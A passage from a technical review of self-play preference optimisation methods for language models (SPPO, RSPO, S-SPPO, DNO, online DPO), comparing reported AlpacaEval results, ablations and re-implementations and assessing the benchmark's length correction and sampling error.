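| Negative entropy | $1/p$ | the standard |
| Reverse KL | $1/p$ | always |
| Forward KL | $q/p^2$ | only if $p \le q$ |
| Chi-squared | $1/q$ | only if $p \ge q$ |

Forward KL violates the assumption when training shifts probability between two answers that are both already more probable than under the reference policy, because its curvature there is too low. Tang and colleagues solve this by combining forward and reverse KL. The reverse term supplies the required curvature, and the forward term cannot reduce it.

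They also state that chi-squared satisfies the condition, but this is inconsistent with the table, which follows from their definition of the divergence. Chi-squared is too flat when probability shifts between two answers that have both become rarer, as most poor answers do during training.

In any case, the theorem has little bearing on the actual runs. Tang and colleagues say the penalty can be added without changing SPPO's hyperparameters. SPPO's default step size is 1,000, while their penalty weights are at most 1. Suppose SPPO's target for an answer's log-ratio is 200. Tang and colleagues estimate reverse KL with the squared log-ratio to the reference, so a weight of 0.5 lowers the exact target to 133 in the first iteration. Both values are far beyond what one iteration can reach, so the penalty seems too weak to matter much.

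### Which penalty works best

Reverse KL made a large difference in the experiments on Mistral-7B. The table gives LC win rates and self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's answers to the same prompt are more varied. Tang and colleagues computed self-BLEU on the first 200 tokens of 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt.

| Penalty | Weight | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Self-BLEU, iter. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
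| None (SPPO) | 0 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 26.70 | 28.78 | 29.97 | 0.739 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 24.88 | 27.90 | 30.09 | 0.760 |
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 25.52 | 32.26 | 34.21 | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.1 and 0.5 | 23.16 | 27.91 | 35.44 | 0.714 |

Reverse KL alone raised the final score by 5.7 points, far more than the differences between the two SPPO runs. The gains from chi-squared and forward KL were about as large as those differences, so they could be due to chance.

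It is also unclear whether adding forward KL to reverse KL helps. The final score was 34.21 with reverse KL alone, 32.24 with a forward weight of 0.01, and 35.44 with a forward weight of 0.1. If forward KL had a real effect, the score would probably not fall and then rise as its weight increased. Run-to-run variation of two or three points would explain this pattern.

Tang and colleagues tested a range of penalty weights on AlpacaEval, the benchmark they use for their main result, but ran SPPO only with its default settings. This gives RSPO an advantage, though probably not enough to explain all of reverse KL's lead.

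RSPO's lead over SPPO is smaller on measures other than AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, RSPO scored 7.75 and SPPO 7.59. On Arena-Hard, RSPO scored 22.9 and SPPO 19.2, but Wu and colleagues had reported 23.3 for SPPO, which would put RSPO slightly behind. Tang and colleagues also scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training. RSPO scored 0.719, SPPO 0.716 and Snorkel AI's model 0.706. RSPO's lead over SPPO is about three times SPPO's lead over the Snorkel model on AlpacaEval, but less than a third of it on ArmoRM's scale.

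### Effects on length and variety

Tang and colleagues found that answers became longer as they increased the weight of a reverse KL or chi-squared penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty should make answers more like the starting model's, and therefore shorter, but only forward KL shortened them, so they combined it with reverse KL.

PairRM also ranked RSPO's final answers above SPPO's 57% of the time on held-out prompts. If the penalty worked by stopping the policy from exploiting PairRM, it should have lowered the policy's win rate under PairRM. Instead, RSPO did better under both PairRM and AlpacaEval's judge. The penalty seems to have helped the policy learn from PairRM, but nobody has explained how. Measuring how far each trained model moved from the starting model would show whether the penalty restrained the policy at all.

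Reverse KL increased variety the most, while forward KL left self-BLEU almost unchanged. This is also surprising, because forward KL is large when a policy drops answers that the reference policy gives, so it should preserve variety. The way Tang and colleagues estimated forward KL may explain the result. They averaged the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, clipped at 10, over the policy's own answers, so the estimate gets no information from answers that the policy has stopped giving. They also tried drawing answers from the reference policy, which avoids this problem, but that version had a lower raw win rate than plain SPPO.

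Two small simulations in the paper show what regularisation can do in principle. In the first, several regions contain equally good answers. Unregularised self-play collapses to a single point, while the regularised version keeps covering the good regions. In the second, the true optimum lies between the starting point and the judge's optimum, so a well-chosen penalty stops the policy close to the true optimum. The benefit depends on this arrangement. If the true optimum lay beyond the judge's, the same penalty would keep the policy further from the true optimum.

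### RSPO on Llama and Gemma

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models.

| Starting model | Method | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Length, iter. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SPPO | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 | 2,066 |
| | Reverse KL, 0.5 | 31.04 | 35.89 | 43.66 | 2,504 |
| | Forward and reverse KL | 30.89 | 34.94 | 41.84 | 2,465 |
| | Forward KL, 0.1 | 26.72 | 32.22 | 36.64 | 1,948 |
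| Gemma 2 | SPPO | 43.68 | 49.24 | 50.54 | 2,471 |
| | Reverse KL, 0.1 | 41.87 | 48.94 | 51.83 | 2,443 |

Reverse KL again beat SPPO, by 4.9 points on Llama and 1.3 on Gemma. On Llama it did better alone than combined with forward KL, whereas on Mistral the combination did better. In the best reverse-KL result on Llama, the answers were 21% longer than SPPO's.

On both models, RSPO trailed SPPO after the first iteration and built most or all of its lead in the third. The tabulated scores end at the third iteration, where the nine-iteration SPPO run peaked. They are evidence that the penalty leads to a higher score at iteration 3, but they don't show whether it prevents a later decline.

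The paper calls the Gemma model Gemma-2-2B-IT, which implies 2 billion parameters, but the model's scores look too high for that size. After one iteration of SPPO, it was already almost five points ahead of Llama-3-8B's final score. The label may be a mistake, since Google also released a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The result can't count as evidence about small models unless someone confirms the size.

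### A reference policy that moves

Unlike RSPO, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) periodically replaces its reference policy with a more recent one. Wang, Ma and colleagues demonstrate the problem it addresses in Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, where standard reinforcement learning methods made poor progress towards the equilibrium, as measured by the final policy's duality gap. They also report substantial improvements on language models, but the poker results cannot show that cycling is what limits those models. Good play in Kuhn poker requires bluffing at random, so a method that settles on fixed moves will do badly, but most prompts may not require such randomness.

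Tang and colleagues argue that MPO's moving reference makes its basic update the same as SPPO's, with several policy updates in each iteration. The moving reference can prevent cycling, but it doesn't limit how far training on the judge's preferences can move the policy from the starting model. RSPO protects against that drift instead by keeping its reference fixed.

### S-SPPO and overconfident verdicts

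Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, blame how the judge, PairRM, scores pairs of answers that say nearly the same thing. They measured how similar the winning and losing answers in each pair were with a text encoder, a small model that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. PairRM often preferred one answer by a large margin even when the similarity was above 0.9. SPPO treats these margins as precise targets, so the policy may learn from meaningless differences.

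S-SPPO makes two changes. The first moves each win rate towards one half in proportion to the similarity $S$ of the two answers:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\left(\hat P - \tfrac12\right).$$

If an answer has a win rate of 90% and $S = 0.9$, the corrected win rate is 54%, and SPPO's target falls from 400 to 40. The second change adds a term to the loss that pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two answers. This term is meant to stop the model from treating different answers as the same once many of its targets are close to zero.

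The correction cannot turn a win into a loss, so an answer that beats all others still does. Cycles also remain, though the equilibrium mixture can shift. Chen, Zhu and colleagues bound the effect of the second change by $2\lambda M$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term and $M$ is its largest possible size. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, and $M = 1$ for normalised representations, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because win rates never exceed 1.

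The reported 47.46% is for Llama-3-8B and uses a different AlpacaEval annotator from the SPPO paper. The annotator is the model and prompt that decide which answer wins. The table gives length-controlled (LC) win rates after the third iteration under both annotators.

| Starting model | Method | SPPO paper's annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SPPO | 28.53 | 34.90 |
| | S-SPPO | 30.84 | 36.13 |
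| Llama-3-8B | SPPO | 38.77 | 44.79 |
| | S-SPPO | 40.95 | 47.46 |

Changing the annotator adds 6.0 points to SPPO's score on Llama, which is more than twice S-SPPO's lead over SPPO with either annotator. Measured as in the SPPO paper, S-SPPO scores 40.95%, below the 43.66% that Tang and colleagues report for reverse-KL RSPO with the same starting model, judge and prompt set.

The ablations on Llama use the second annotator. Correcting the win rates alone gave 46.16%, pushing the representations apart alone gave 45.20%, and doing both gave 47.46%. Two other encoders gave similar results, 46.9% and 47.7%. The correction adds about five seconds to a 66-minute iteration.

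The 44.79% baseline in these ablations is the score of the SPPO model that Wu and colleagues released. At the end of each iteration, Wu and colleagues report keeping the model from the first pass over the prompts, while Chen, Zhu and colleagues report keeping the one with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. Some of the improvement may come from this difference. Comparisons among the S-SPPO variants avoid this problem, but they differ by only one or two points.

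SPPO's runs on Llama are weak evidence that it was unstable. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 30.1 to 29.8, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe as a severe collapse. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of one such score is about two points, so the fall could be chance. SPPO's MT-Bench score fell by 0.08 on a ten-point scale, and its AlpacaEval score rose by nine points over the same three iterations.

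### Cycling, unreliable verdicts or drift

Cycling has the least support of the explanations for declining scores. Wu and colleagues had PairRM compare eleven models from their experiments, and the results fit a single ranking in which every model beats all those below it. The first SPPO iterate beat the starting model 65.1% of the time, the second beat the first 59.5%, and the third beat the second 57.7%. If each model had a single hidden score, these results would imply that the third iterate beats the starting model 78.9% of the time, close to the actual 78.1%. Averages over many prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts, but there is no sign of a cycle among the models overall.

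Zhang and colleagues' results with and without the pull provide a second test. A reward model gives every answer a single score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. If the pull helped only by suppressing cycles, it should have helped only with the preference model. But it added 2.2 points with the reward model and 1.0 with the preference model. The difference between these gains is small, but unless both are due to chance, the pull must have some benefit other than preventing cycles.

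The evidence on unreliable verdicts differs by the kind of error, but SPPO tolerates random error in its win-rate estimates. Wu and colleagues tested this by estimating each answer's win rate from one comparison, between the best and worst answers, instead of from comparisons with all five. The final length-controlled win rate was 28.26%, almost the same as the original 28.53%, and the answers were shorter.

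More comparisons cannot correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies a related fault, in which a reward model reverses its preference after a change that preserves an answer's meaning. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to distinguish stable features from unstable ones. S-SPPO's correction addresses this kind of error, and the correction alone gains 1.4 points, which is consistent with the diagnosis. But the correction also makes SPPO's targets smaller overall, which has much the same effect as a smaller step size. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to shrink every target by the correction's average amount, regardless of how similar the answers are.

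The prompts can limit progress too. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) measures a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of several of the model's answers. Training on difficult prompts worked less well than training on easy ones, and adding difficult prompts to the training set slightly lowered performance. Neither introducing them gradually nor building better preference pairs helped, though stronger models nearly closed the gap. Nan and colleagues point to insufficient exploration, since a policy cannot learn from good answers that it never writes. Both problems would explain a plateau in scores better than a decline.

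The falls in LC win rate fit best with the policy drifting towards answers that the preference model scores wrongly. The clearest case is iterative IPO, which PairRM rated higher at each iteration while its LC win rate dropped. The nine-iteration SPPO run looks similar, with answers that keep getting longer and an LC win rate that falls, but the published table does not include PairRM's ratings. If those ratings kept rising after iteration 3, the policy was learning to produce answers that PairRM rated higher but AlpacaEval's judge did not. If they fell too, the training itself was failing, and a better judge alone would not have fixed it.

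## Independent re-implementation and use by other developers

Most repeat runs of SPIN and SPPO come from researchers presenting a rival method. Tsai and colleagues at the chip-design software company Synopsys, however, had no method of their own to promote when they rebuilt direct Nash optimisation (DNO) from its published description. Their paper appeared in 2026, but the runs date from 2024.

### The update and its loss

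Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from the same exact update as SPPO. With the win rate $r_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t)$ as the reward, the target for the next policy is

$$\pi^*_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{r_t(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty towards the previous iterate, which is the inverse of SPPO's step size. Like INPO, DNO takes two answers at a time, so the normalising constant cancels. It minimises a cross-entropy loss:

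$$L_{\text{DNO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[z \log \hat z + (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)\big],$$

$$z = \sigma\big(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2)\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right).$$

The loss is lowest when $\hat z = z$ for every pair, and the target policy achieves this. If one answer wins 70% of the time and another 30%, the gap in reward is 0.4 and $z$ is 60%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the first answer against the second must then rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55.

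In DNO, unlike in INPO, the two answers can come from any source, including a stronger model, because $z$ depends only on how each answer does against the current model. Rosset and colleagues prove that after training on $N$ pairs, the squared total-variation distance between the learned policy and the target is at most of order $C/N$. The factor $C$ is large when the training answers cover the two policies' own answers poorly, and nobody can guarantee that it is small for a language model.

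They also derive a guarantee of improvement. The target policy maximises $P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$, and leaving the model unchanged already scores one half, so

$$P(\pi^*_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

In the cycle of three answers, the same update meets this guarantee in every round but still drifts away from the equilibrium. As with SPPO, only the average of all iterates provably converges.

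### How the practical version becomes iterated DPO

Nobody can compute exact win rates for a language model's answers, so Rosset and colleagues run a simpler procedure. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo contributes a sixth.
2. GPT-4 Turbo scores all six side by side on a six-point rubric that rewards relevance, correctness and concision.
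3. Any answer that scores at least 5 can be a winner, and any answer at least two points lower can be its loser. One point is enough if the winner is the model's own.
4. Some old pairs return, up to 30% of those from the previous iteration and 15% of those from the one before.
5. The model trains on the pairs for at most one pass with the DPO loss and the current model as the reference policy.

DPO treats the winner of every pair as certain, which corresponds to $z = 1$. But win rates differ by at most 1, so $z$ cannot exceed $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Rosset and colleagues multiply both the reward and $\beta$ by a constant $c$, which moves $z$ towards 1 without changing the target policy. With $c = 10$, a gap of 0.4 gives a $z$ of 98%. The margin in step 3 removes pairs with small gaps, which would need an even larger $c$ to bring $z$ close to 1.

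Tsai and colleagues point out that two points on a rubric are not a measured gap in win rate, so the quality of this approximation is unknown. They used $\beta = 0.1$ in the DPO loss. If $c$ were 10, the penalty in the original update would be 0.01, equivalent to an SPPO step size of 100, at which the theorem about the average policy guarantees almost nothing.

The rubric also removes much of the reason for playing a preference game, because the judge gives each answer a single number and the pairs for one prompt therefore can't form a cycle. In practice, DNO is iterated DPO with careful rules for choosing pairs, as Rosset and colleagues acknowledge, so its benchmark scores are weak evidence for or against aiming at a Nash equilibrium.

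### The original results

The best-known DNO result is a 33% length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, from the 7-billion-parameter model Orca-2.5. That result came from a large run with about 600,000 prompts and six iterations.

| | Start | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 | Iter. 5 | Iter. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 10.76 | 8.96 | 14.61 | 21.81 | 22.93 | 32.06 | 33.05 |
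| Average length (characters) | 1,174 | 2,795 | 2,782 | 2,539 | 3,033 | 2,856 | 2,683 |
| MT-Bench | 6.88 | 6.53 | 7.42 | 7.21 | 7.24 | 6.75 | 6.97 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is a raw win rate. The length-controlled win rate rose by 22 points, and two more passes of ordinary SFT would have produced five of those. The overall MT-Bench score hardly changed. The run cost about \$34,000 for GPT-4's scoring and \$6,000 for generating answers in each iteration.

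The comparison with other methods used the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. DNO and SPIN each ran for three iterations.

| Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76 | 6.99 | 1,174 |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 11.62 | 7.96 | 1,420 |
| SPIN | 16.18 | 16.13 | 1,922 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback's own pairs | 19.49 | 18.22 | 1,884 |
| DNO, only pairs that GPT-4 Turbo's answer wins | 21.61 | 19.21 | 1,795 |
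| DNO | 22.59 | 24.97 | 2,228 |

This is also an independent test of SPIN, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the fixed winners. SPIN raised the win rate but lowered the GSM8K score from 63.5 to 44.8, whereas Chen and colleagues had seen that score rise by 12 points. DNO lost nine points on GSM8K, so something in the shared setup probably contributed. The starting model may be one cause, since it was already much better at school mathematics than the one Chen and colleagues used.

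The SPIN papers left open whether new rounds help because the answers are fresh or because the reference policy moves. In another experiment that bears on this question, Rosset and colleagues pooled and shuffled the pairs from all three DNO iterations, then trained the original model on them in one pass. Its LC win rate was 18.58%, four points below DNO's. Since the answers were the same, moving the reference or training on the pairs in order seems to matter in itself. However, the comparison rests on one run of each method, and the shuffled version scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.70 to 7.48.

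### The re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues

Tsai and colleagues applied DNO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo. They trained with LoRA and split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one for each iteration. In a second pair of runs, they replaced GPT-4o as the judge with a larger open-weight model from the same family.

| Model and judge | Measure | Start | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 |
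|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPT-4o | LC win rate | 31.71 | 39.01 | 41.57 | 45.32 |
| | Raw win rate | 35.51 | 43.04 | 44.66 | 48.26 |
| | Average length | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Llama, Llama 3.1 70B | LC win rate | 31.71 | 37.35 | 40.01 | 40.13 |
| Mistral, GPT-4o | LC win rate | 6.77 | 9.94 | 13.62 | 18.44 |
| | Raw win rate | 5.47 | 10.64 | 13.45 | 18.53 |
| | Average length | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |
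| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | LC win rate | 6.77 | 16.40 | 14.29 | 16.30 |

These win rates were measured against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge, so they cannot be compared with the original 33% or the published SPPO scores. In this setup, Llama's LC win rate rose by 13.6 points and passed the 41.40% of Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times its size. DPO on UltraFeedback's ready-made pairs reached only 37.02%.

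With GPT-4o as judge, both models improved at every iteration. The runs stopped after the third iteration, where SPPO peaked in the nine-iteration experiment, so they don't show whether DNO would have declined later. One warning sign is that the Mistral model's answers grew to more than five times their original length, and its raw win rate against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, fell from 40.17% to 37.85% in the last iteration.

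The open-weight judges kept 62% of the LC gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. With Mistral Large as judge, though, the whole gain came in the first iteration. The open-weight judge did the scoring, but Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the sixth answer, so these runs do not show that DNO works without a proprietary model.

SPPO and online DPO did badly in the same study. In online DPO, the current model writes new answers for every batch and trains on the judge's verdicts immediately. On Llama, SPPO ended at 31.28% and online DPO at 29.92%, both below the starting model's 31.71%. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion about either method. They tried only two learning rates, and the choice between them changed win rates by 5 to 10 points across their experiments. SPPO's deficit is also far smaller than the sampling error of a single evaluation, which is almost two points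 on the raw win rate. When Zhang and colleagues ran SPPO as a baseline for INPO, it doubled their starting model's LC win rate, so the method can work for developers other than its inventors.

### What the ablations show

Tsai and colleagues then tested Llama with parts of the procedure removed one at a time, using GPT-4o as the judge. These runs used a separate configuration, in which the full procedure scored 43.90%.

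| Version | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always wins, as in SPIN | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer wins | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
| No replay of old pairs | 35.00 | 41.61 | 2,489 |

Each removal lowered the score by 6 to 10 LC points. The version without replay started from an SFT model and scored 9.9 points below the matching run with replay, which scored 44.92%.

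Three of the four reduced versions come within a point of the full procedure in raw win rate, although replay is worth 3.5 points in the matched comparison. Most of the measured benefit therefore depends on the correction for length. The correction raises the full procedure above its raw win rate and lowers every reduced version below its own, even though the full procedure produced the longest answers. Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated the correction for answers this long.

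The number of sampled answers per prompt and the minimum margin each had little effect on the length-controlled (LC) win rate. It stayed between 43.90% and 45.96% with one, three, five or seven answers, and between 36.60% and 38.99% with minimum margins from one to five points, even though the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815 as the margin rose.

The margin experiment also casts doubt on the first set of ablations. It used its own scripts and at most 2,000 training steps per iteration. In it, the complete procedure at the default margin of two scored 37.72%, about six points below the full procedure in the table and within three points of every version with a part missing. Differences in implementation can evidently lower the score almost as much as leaving out GPT-4o's answers.

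The three rules for choosing pairs ranked in the same order in the original experiments, but the sizes of the differences varied. Keeping only the pairs in which the stronger model's answer won lowered scores by 1.0 LC point and 5.8 raw points in Rosset and colleagues' study, and by 5.9 LC points and 3.2 raw points in Tsai and colleagues' study. The rule that lets the model's own answers win seems to help in both studies, though it is hard to say how much.

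### Self-play or distillation from a teacher

DNO trains the model both on comparisons among its own answers, which is self-play, and on the answers of a stronger model, which is a form of distillation. The run with one sample per prompt separates the two best, because every new pair compares the model's answer with GPT-4o's rather than two of the model's own. This run scored 44.90%, a point above the run with five samples, with a tenth as many pairs. Once GPT-4o's answers were available, comparisons among the model's own answers, the only kind SPPO and INPO use, brought no detectable improvement on the benchmark.

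Training on those comparisons alone, without GPT-4o's answers, gained 5.3 LC points over the starting model. The full procedure gained 12.2, so by this measure GPT-4o's answers supplied more than half of the improvement. By raw win rate the gains were 5.4 and 6.3 points, so GPT-4o's answers added only 0.9. The run without them still learned from a teacher, because GPT-4o chose the winner of each comparison.

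In the original study, SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised Orca-2.5's LC win rate by less than a point, while every method that also used rejected answers raised it by at least five points. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, a short talk with the same title as the paper, Rosset (2024) explains the difference by saying that ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to emulate good behaviour but does not target the model's own mistakes. The scores fit that explanation, which implies that the stronger model's answer is useful mainly as a contrast to what the model currently writes.

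The model's own answers also won more often as training went on. In the Llama run, they were the winners in 49% of new pairs in the first iteration and 72% in the third. In the Mistral run, the share rose from 33% to 77%. Some of this rise may reflect the scoring, because GPT-4o's average rating of its own answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over the Llama run, although it had written them all in advance. That fall could be due to the different prompts in each iteration or to GPT-4o scoring the six answers side by side.

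Tsai and colleagues name two controls they did not run, both of which use DPO on fixed data. One would give DPO the same training budget as the ablation runs. The other would run DPO on the pairs from DNO's first iteration, to show whether later rounds of sampling improve the results. They also did not run SFT on GPT-4o's answers, which would be a third useful control.

GPT-4o's roles make all these comparisons harder to interpret. It wrote the sixth answer, scored the candidates, and was both opponent and judge on the benchmark. A judge tends to favour models trained on its own output (preference leakage), so part of the gain may come from resembling GPT-4o. Using GPT-4-0613 as the opponent doesn't solve this, since GPT-4o remained the judge. Each configuration also ran only once, and no people rated the answers. The study is good evidence that DNO raises AlpacaEval scores on two more models,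 but much weaker evidence about which parts of DNO are responsible.

### Preference training in released and specialised models

Technical reports from 2026 describe several kinds of preference training, which differ in how often the model generates new answers. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, describes a second DPO stage that involves no self-play because its records of research tasks were not generated by the policy being trained. The developers identify pivotal decisions in each record, such as whether to call a search tool before answering, and pair a better continuation with a worse one. This stage prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

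*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two rounds of DPO for a model specialised in explaining the internal features of other models. The SFT model generates the data for the first round and serves as its reference. The model from the first round fills both roles in the second. DNO's practical version uses the same loop.

In preference training for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models led by two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, the current model generates new answers for every batch (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The 8-billion-parameter version generates 12 answers to each prompt, and the 70-billion one generates 8. A separate model, Qwen3.6-27B, rates their helpfulness, and the best and worst form a pair for a DPO update. One pass covers 242,688 prompts and takes less than 12 hours. Xu and colleagues call this online DPO and don't mention SPPO or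 Nash methods in describing the stage.

Their tests on the smaller model include IFEval and Multi-IF, which measure instruction following without a judge. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers moved the IFEval score from 80.2 to 80.0, while online DPO, which uses fresh answers from the model being trained, raised it to 86.1. On Multi-IF, the score rose from 74.0 to 77.2 with fixed answers and to 81.4 with fresh ones. The fixed set also had a different judge and a broader rubric, so the fresh answers may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that training on a model's own answers can bring gains that don't depend on a chatbot judge's preferences.

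The 70-billion-parameter model did not respond as well. Online DPO alone made its answers short and brittle, so Xu and colleagues first trained it with ordinary DPO on answers from a pool of 24 models, then ran online DPO. The two stages together raised the average answer length from 253 to 495 tokens, reduced degenerate outputs from 10.6% to 3.3%, and changed both instruction-following scores by no more than a point. Online DPO alone may have worked less well because earlier reinforcement learning had left the model prone to short answers, and a judge can only choose among the answers a model writes. If so, the other models' answers supplied what its own samples lacked, much as GPT-4o's answers may have done in DNO.

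## AlpacaEval as a measuring instrument

Most of the evidence for SPPO, INPO and the methods built on them is a single metric, the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Papers often claim progress based on a difference of two or three points. How much such a difference means depends on how the benchmark calculates the win rate and on what besides better answers can change it.

### From 805 prompts to a win rate

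AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are meant to resemble what people typed into a web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. For each prompt, the judge receives the evaluated model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answer in random order, and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. One evaluation costs about \$10.

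Long answers win more often, and the benchmark's developers at first did not correct for this because human annotators had a similar tendency. On about 650 instructions with four human ratings each, a GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu. Individual people agreed with the majority 65.7% of the time, and a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed 62.2% of the time. But once model developers were competing on the leaderboard, writing longer answers became an easy way to gain points.

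### Taking length out of the score

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

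The model term is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers to prompt $x$, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts, and $\phi$ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph has a smaller effect than the one before. In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients are fitted separately for each model, so adding a model does not change older scores. The LC win rate is the average prediction over all prompts with the length term set to zero.

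Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model term is −0.4, $\phi$ is 1 and the prompt term is zero. At equal length, the model's predicted chance of winning is 40%. If its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.76, the log-odds are 0.36 and the predicted chance of winning is 59%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

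| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Standard: raw | Standard: LC | Verbose: raw | Verbose: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The correction removes nearly all of the effect for Mixtral but leaves a range of 12 points for Claude 2.1. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

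Length control matters a good deal for self-play. With it, one Snorkel AI entry, trained with iterative DPO on PairRM's rankings and using the best of 16 answers, dropped from a 34.9% win rate to 30.0% and fell eight places on the leaderboard. GPT-4-0613, whose answers averaged only 1,140 characters, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose twenty places.

The regression can learn the effect of length only if the length difference varies across prompts. If a model's answers are far longer than the baseline's on almost every prompt, the tanh term stays near 1 and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the model's quality. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on $\phi$ to stop developers from gaining points by truncating their worst answers. In this case, the penalty makes the regression attribute most of the advantage to the model's quality. This may be why the Mistral model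 trained with DNO, whose answers had grown more than fivefold, had almost the same raw and LC win rates.

### Agreement with human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous models' answers to their own prompt and asks them to vote. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test of this increase gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is not certain. The researchers call Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may also judge by surface features and miss factual errors.

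A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, used only 20 leading models and found a correlation of 0.92, or 0.88 after adjusting the human votes for length and formatting. Even these 20 differ far more than the models in a typical self-play paper, which are trained from the same starting model on the same prompts. The correlation is good evidence that AlpacaEval distinguishes weak chatbots from strong ones, but little evidence that a model scoring 44% is better than one scoring 39%.

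### Which published gaps exceed sampling error

If each of $n$ prompts is a win with probability $p$, the standard error of the win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{805}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points at } p = 0.3.$$

This is an approximation for LC scores. The judge outputs probabilities instead of wins and losses, which lowers the error a little, but estimating the length effect probably raises it. The squared standard errors of two independent scores add, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points and must reach about 4.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

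The table applies the formula to LC win rates from the self-play experiments.

| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO and its starting model, Mistral-7B | 28.53 and 17.11 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| INPO and SPPO, same judge | 42.6 and 32.8 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| RSPO and SPPO, Mistral-7B | 35.44 and 28.53 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| RSPO and SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 43.66 and 38.77 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
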